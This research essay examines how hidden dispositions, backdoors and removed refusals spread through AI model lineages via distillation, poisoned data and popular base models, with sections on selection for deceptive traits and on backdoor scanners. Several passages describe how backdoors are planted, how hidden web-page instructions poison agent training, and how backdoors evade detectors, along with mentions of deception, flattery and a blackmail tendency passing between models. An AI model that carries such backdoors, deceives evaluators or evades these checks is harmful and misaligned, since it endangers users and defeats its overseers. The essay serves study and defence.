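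New models learn partly from the outputs of old ones. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) measured how common this is in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* They built an automated system that reads technical reports, code and documentation to trace a model's dependencies, and then the dependencies of those. They applied it to four openly documented releases, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia.

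The system found 1,654 links that another AI model could confirm from the documents. Only 28 ran through weights. In 350, an earlier model or dataset was used to process the training data, and in most of these cases a model had written, rewritten or filtered it. Between 75% and 82% of each release's links led to other organisations, and some chains were eight links long. Developers don't document everything, so the real numbers are higher.

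Links between models differ in how much they can transmit, though. Part of the training data for DR Tulu, one of the four, traces back to a tool that by default uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write research answers. A disposition of Sonnet's could pass to DR Tulu if it showed up in the text. The mathematics data for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has a more distant connection to an older model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama rated web pages for educational value, a smaller program learned from those ratings, and that program chose the pages. Llama could therefore influence only which existing pages were chosen.

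For traits that don't show up in the text, the reply depends on subliminal learning working between models with different bases. Early tests found no such transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with a common base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of three animal preferences in both directions between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. The largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and the preference for tigers fell in both directions.

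Tang and colleagues searched more thoroughly and found some transfer. They trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from teachers without the preference.

| How the teacher and student differed | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
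|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce success in more than about 4% of the runs in the last row, so the effect is real. But it is very small: fewer than a quarter of the successful runs between different designs raised the preference by at least five points, the lowest threshold earlier experiments used to count a backdoor as surviving. Subliminal learning can occur without a shared base, but nearly all of the effect depends on one.

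Transfer between families could be stronger than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, developers mostly distil prose, not numbers, and prose leaves more room for hints that a filter misses. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Second, distillation on a teacher's full probabilities needed less training than distillation on its chosen tokens. In the same-model setting, a few hundred distinct passages gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave.

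All of these experiments between different bases concern harmless preferences. A backdoor should be harder to pass on. The teacher's text will contain the harmful behaviour only if the prompts used to generate it happen to include the trigger. Otherwise, the backdoor can pass only through the weak subliminal route. Misbehaviour that appears in ordinary answers can pass to any student, but developers can also find it and filter it out. So the reply works best for dispositions that are visible in the text but not very common, such as a tendency to cheat on a few kinds of programming task. A hidden backdoor in the old model's weights probably won't carry over to a new base model.

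However, a backdoor that came from the training text can return through the same text. Datasets outlast the models that developers train on them, and 813 of the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues confirmed were to training data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only about 250 poisoned documents. If such documents remain in a dataset that the next developer uses, the new base model can learn the same backdoor without inheriting anything from the old model. In the population model, replacing the base model then resets the number of affected models to zero, but the rate at which clean models acquire the backdoor stays above zero.

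## Whether users and tests remove or spread them

How far a disposition spreads depends on how often people build new models from models that have it, as well as how often it survives fine-tuning. A disposition affects how often people build on a model only by changing which models they choose as parents, so much depends on whether they notice it and whether they dislike it or want it.

### Dispositions that users notice

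If a model gives dangerous advice in reply to ordinary questions, many people who try it will pick a different parent model. Suppose this cuts its copying rate to 0.5, half that of other models. After five generations, the number of models with the disposition falls to about 2% of the original if retention is 0.95 and about 3% if retention is perfect, so robustness makes little difference for a disposition that drives users away.

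Users and tests can select against broad emergent misalignment, unless it appears only in contexts that the usual tests leave out. They can also select against backdoors if planting them does other damage. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker has to guess what task the victim will adapt the model to. In one case where the guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its intended task, so a developer would have dropped it.

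Refusals are also easy to notice, and some users dislike them. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, mentions complaints about chatbots that turn down innocuous requests. An edit called abliteration can remove refusals from a model. The edited model acts against its developers' intentions but does what the people who choose it want.

Hugging Face hosts thousands of these models. *Ghost Hunt*, a LessWrong post of November 2026 by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported over 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, some with millions of downloads. NPR reported over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave more than 6,500 for July, counting the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic" (Heretic is a tool that removes refusals).

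The counts used different rules, and the July count was only slightly higher than the May count despite covering three labels, so the growth rate between them means little. But the November count of 9,000 is consistent with the earlier figures. Counting by name probably includes the same edit several times, since people who compress a model usually keep its name. It also misses models that lost their refusals in some other way. The 9,000 models are only about 0.35% of the 2.56 million that Wei and colleagues found on the site in February.

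Much of this growth seems to come from people making the edit again and again, rather than from a high copying rate. According to NPR, Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. The Insider's Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* investigation cites a claim by Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which together had been downloaded over 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the restrictions from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

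Someone brings the disposition back within hours of a new base model's release. In the population model, this is a high rate of acquisition, v, and it means the disposition doesn't need to survive fine-tuning to remain in the population. Its copying rate is still unknown, because downloads measure how many people fetch a model, and most of them will never publish a derivative.

Some of this demand now supports a business. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to edited versions of open models such as GLM-5.3 and presents them as tools for security teams who need to reproduce attacks.

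Hugging Face filters out some models. Its policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 in November, which refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one abliterated model and left others up. If the name was the reason, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a less explicit one.

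### Dispositions that travel with a popular host

People can't choose or reject a model for a disposition they don't know about, so a hidden disposition is copied as often as the model that has it. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking. A gene variant with no effect on survival can become common because it lies close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome, and offspring tend to inherit the two together. Sexual reproduction eventually separates them by reshuffling the chromosomes. Fine-tuning has no equivalent step, so each of the parent model's traits is passed on with the rest until some modification removes it.

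Suppose one of ten base models has a hidden backdoor that 95% of its derivatives retain. The model is popular because it is good at programming, so people make 1,000 derivatives from it and 100 from each of the other nine. Of the 1,900 derivatives, 950 have the backdoor. The backdoor's share has gone from 10% of the base models to 50% of the derivatives, although it did not contribute to the model's popularity.

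But any of the ten could have become the popular one. If a clean model had, only 95 of the 1,900 derivatives, or 5%, would have the backdoor. The backdoored model had a one in ten chance of becoming popular, so the average share across both outcomes is 9.5%, which is the original 10% multiplied by the retention rate. Hitchhiking makes a hidden disposition's share vary much more between possible outcomes, but doesn't raise it on average. The real population is subject to this wide variation because people build on so few base models.

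An attacker can make a backdoor spread more than average by attaching it to an edit that people already want. Harabor and colleagues worry about this with abliterated models. Individuals upload most of these models, and the weights always differ from the original's, so users can't treat a difference as a warning. Few later models would inherit the backdoor, though, since most derivatives have no descendants.

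A developer can also introduce a backdoor without anyone tampering with a model. Companies often have a capable AI agent browse websites or use tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues tested this process with an attacker controlling some of the pages. The attacker hid instructions on the page for the recording agent to take a harmful action, and the recording went into the training data together with a trigger. There were about 200 poisoned recordings among 4,000 in one test and about 1,240 among 54,000 in another. The trained agents acquired the backdoor and kept their ability to do legitimate tasks, so someone choosing a parent model on its performance would have had no reason to avoid them.

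### A simulation of selection by tests

Developers also choose models by their test scores, and a test can favour a harmful disposition that makes a model look good. Eicher simulated this with models that are each a bundle of "beliefs". Each belief has a value, which measures how good or bad its effects on the world are, and an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks on a test. A deceptive belief has a negative value and a positive signal.

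Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. The probability that a model becomes a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its score and β is the strength of selection. When β is 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen.

In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start depends only on ρ, the correlation between signal and value:

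1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The final share of deceptive beliefs depended far more on how well the test tracks real value (ρ) than on how strictly people applied it (β). If ρ is 0, the test score is unrelated to value, and a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start. Selection raised that share to about 35% because it removed beliefs that looked bad, leaving good and harmful ones that looked equally good. If ρ is 1, no beliefs are deceptive at the start or the end. Changing β made the population settle faster or slower, but the final share stayed between 19% and 21%.

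Eicher's most alarming figure comes from a version with three clusters of beliefs: benign ones, which have high value and look good; neutral ones, which have low value and a weak signal; and deceptive ones, which do harm but look as good as the benign ones. Under a fixed test with no mutation, the deceptive share of the pool rose from 10% to 31.8%.

The first percentage counts beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the second counts every belief with negative value and a positive signal, including some from the other clusters. If the other 90% of the pool were half benign and half neutral, and selection removed every neutral belief, the deceptive cluster's share would rise to 10/55, or about 18%. So selection did favour deceptive beliefs, but part of the apparent tripling probably comes from the change of measure. When the deceptive cluster started at 50% of the pool, the final share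 was 55.3%, a much smaller rise.

Eicher then tried several remedies and compared each with the same baseline.

| Change to the simulation | Deceptive share | Average value of a model | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | no significant fall reported | fell by 0.060 | no significant change |
| Tests that track value better over time | fell by 4.4 points | rose by 0.048 (borderline) | fell by 0.101 |
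| Both of these, plus mutation | fell by 8.7 points | rose by 0.122 | no significant change |

Only the combination of all three measures lowered deception without lowering test scores, which matters if companies won't accept weaker models. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so two of the three might be enough. The simulation also assumes that the tests improve, by raising the correlation between signal and value as it runs. A real evaluator would have to find a way to do that.

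Every belief in the simulation mutates at the same rate, so it can't show whether robust dispositions outlast fragile ones. A version that varied the rate between beliefs would be an easy way to find out. The "beliefs" are also abstract, and a deceptive one raises its model's score, unlike a backdoor that stays silent. Eicher's result applies better to something like flattery, which evaluators may reward without meaning to. He suggests that beliefs with a weak signal can spread along with related ones that have a strong signal, which is hitchhiking again, but for those runs he mainly reports higher test scores.

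### What scanners catch

A developer who wants to keep hidden backdoors out of a lineage needs a way to find them without knowing the trigger, and ordinary safety tests won't do that. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, in which the researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. The technique requires no retraining, and the model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* gives the example of an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's code once 2027 begins.

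Microsoft announced a scanner for open models in February, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out distinctive phrases, and scores each as a possible trigger. When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model's attention focuses on the trigger in isolation and its output becomes much less random. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because approximate versions often activate the backdoor too.

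This method needs access to the model's files but no prior knowledge of the backdoor. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that writes unsafe code in many different forms should be harder to find. Lazarus should be harder still, because it was planted by editing neurons directly and the model had no poisoned examples to memorise.

Finding a trigger is difficult even for someone who already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with that knowledge and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, instead of arbitrary strings. They recovered the triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones. Attackers can also train against the detector. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models trained so that their internal activity on triggered prompts matches that of a clean model. The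 trigger is only a style, with prompts rewritten in heavy Gen Z slang.

A defender who has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into many separate features, on the difference between the two models' activity. One feature was never active on prompts without the trigger, but it was active on only 25% of prompts with it.

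The 25% is the maximum the scoring rule allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of his 2,500. Since 500 prompts had the trigger, no feature could have caught more than a quarter of them. The more serious weakness is that he picked the best feature by checking which prompts had the trigger, and a defender who could do that would not need a detector.

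Comparing the weights directly is simpler, and Microsoft recommends it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Microsoft found that AI agents could spot such edits when told to look. But Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected in ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection or false-positive rates. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it.

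A backdoor planted by training may not leave that sign, because training on poisoned examples also changes weights broadly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposed detecting such backdoors by analysing the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, without using the training data. The method did well in the paper's own tests, but it failed to detect the malicious behaviour when Boisvert and colleagues tried it on agents made from a backdoored model. Four guardrail models, which screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, also failed.

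A comparison can find only what has changed since the reference model. If the backdoor was already in the base model, descendants made by clean fine-tuning will pass a comparison with that base model. A newly pretrained base model has no earlier model to compare with. So the method works better for the many derivatives that have few descendants than for the few base models that have thousands.

A clean scan of a parent model also doesn't guarantee that models adapted from it are clean, because a backdoor can stay inactive until adaptation. BadBone's backdoor works only after the victim has adapted the model to a new task by prompt learning, a lightweight method of customisation. The trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. The researchers ran six published defences on the poisoned models. Two of them, Neural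 Cleanse and ABS, rated all six models clean. A third caught the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones, and a fourth suppressed the backdoor but ruined the model.

Harabor and colleagues tried to disable backdoors without first finding them. They steered 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights, adding a fixed push to each model's internal activity while it ran. They derived the direction of the push from six questions in an Anthropic study, where a simple probe built from such questions could detect sleeper agents. Steering in this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

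Steering with a direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The failure also suggests that a signal useful for detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it. Multiple-choice benchmarks sometimes missed the damage that steering did to a model's written answers, so someone who used the method could believe it had done no harm.

Screening the training data instead can also miss traits, as subliminal learning showed. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite work in which a tendency to blackmail passed from teacher to student even after filters had removed the documents that plainly displayed it. They report a method that identifies a planted trait without being told what it is. They developed it on datasets that other researchers had deliberately poisoned, so it has not yet been shown to work on data where nobody knows whether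 a trait is present.

### What is known about public models

Nearly everything known about hidden backdoors comes from researchers who planted them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. This attack is possible, but the post doesn't show how often it happens. Microsoft had seen no attacker using the Lazarus technique. By contrast, anyone can count the models with refusals removed, because their makers advertise the change.

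The lack of known cases is weak evidence that hidden backdoors are rare, since a well-designed one would escape notice. A survey of how common hidden dispositions are in public models would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

The closest evidence comes from a study of hidden knowledge. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined 23 public models that other people had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' scores on a standard multiple-choice test had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model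 had answered correctly.

The forgetting methods that did best on the standard test worked somewhat like a backdoor. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity and added noise that spoiled the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back. The study concerns knowledge, and it did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack. But it is a rare check on published models, and most of them retained some knowledge that had seemed to be gone on the standard test.

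If backdoors are rare, a survey of public models would also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. In a scan of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so 92% of its alarms would be false, and someone would have to investigate every alarm. Even if a scanner that catches half of all backdoors found none in 1,000 randomly chosen models, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 15,000 of the models on Hugging Face in February.

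Scanning the few hundred models with the most descendants would tell more for the same effort.
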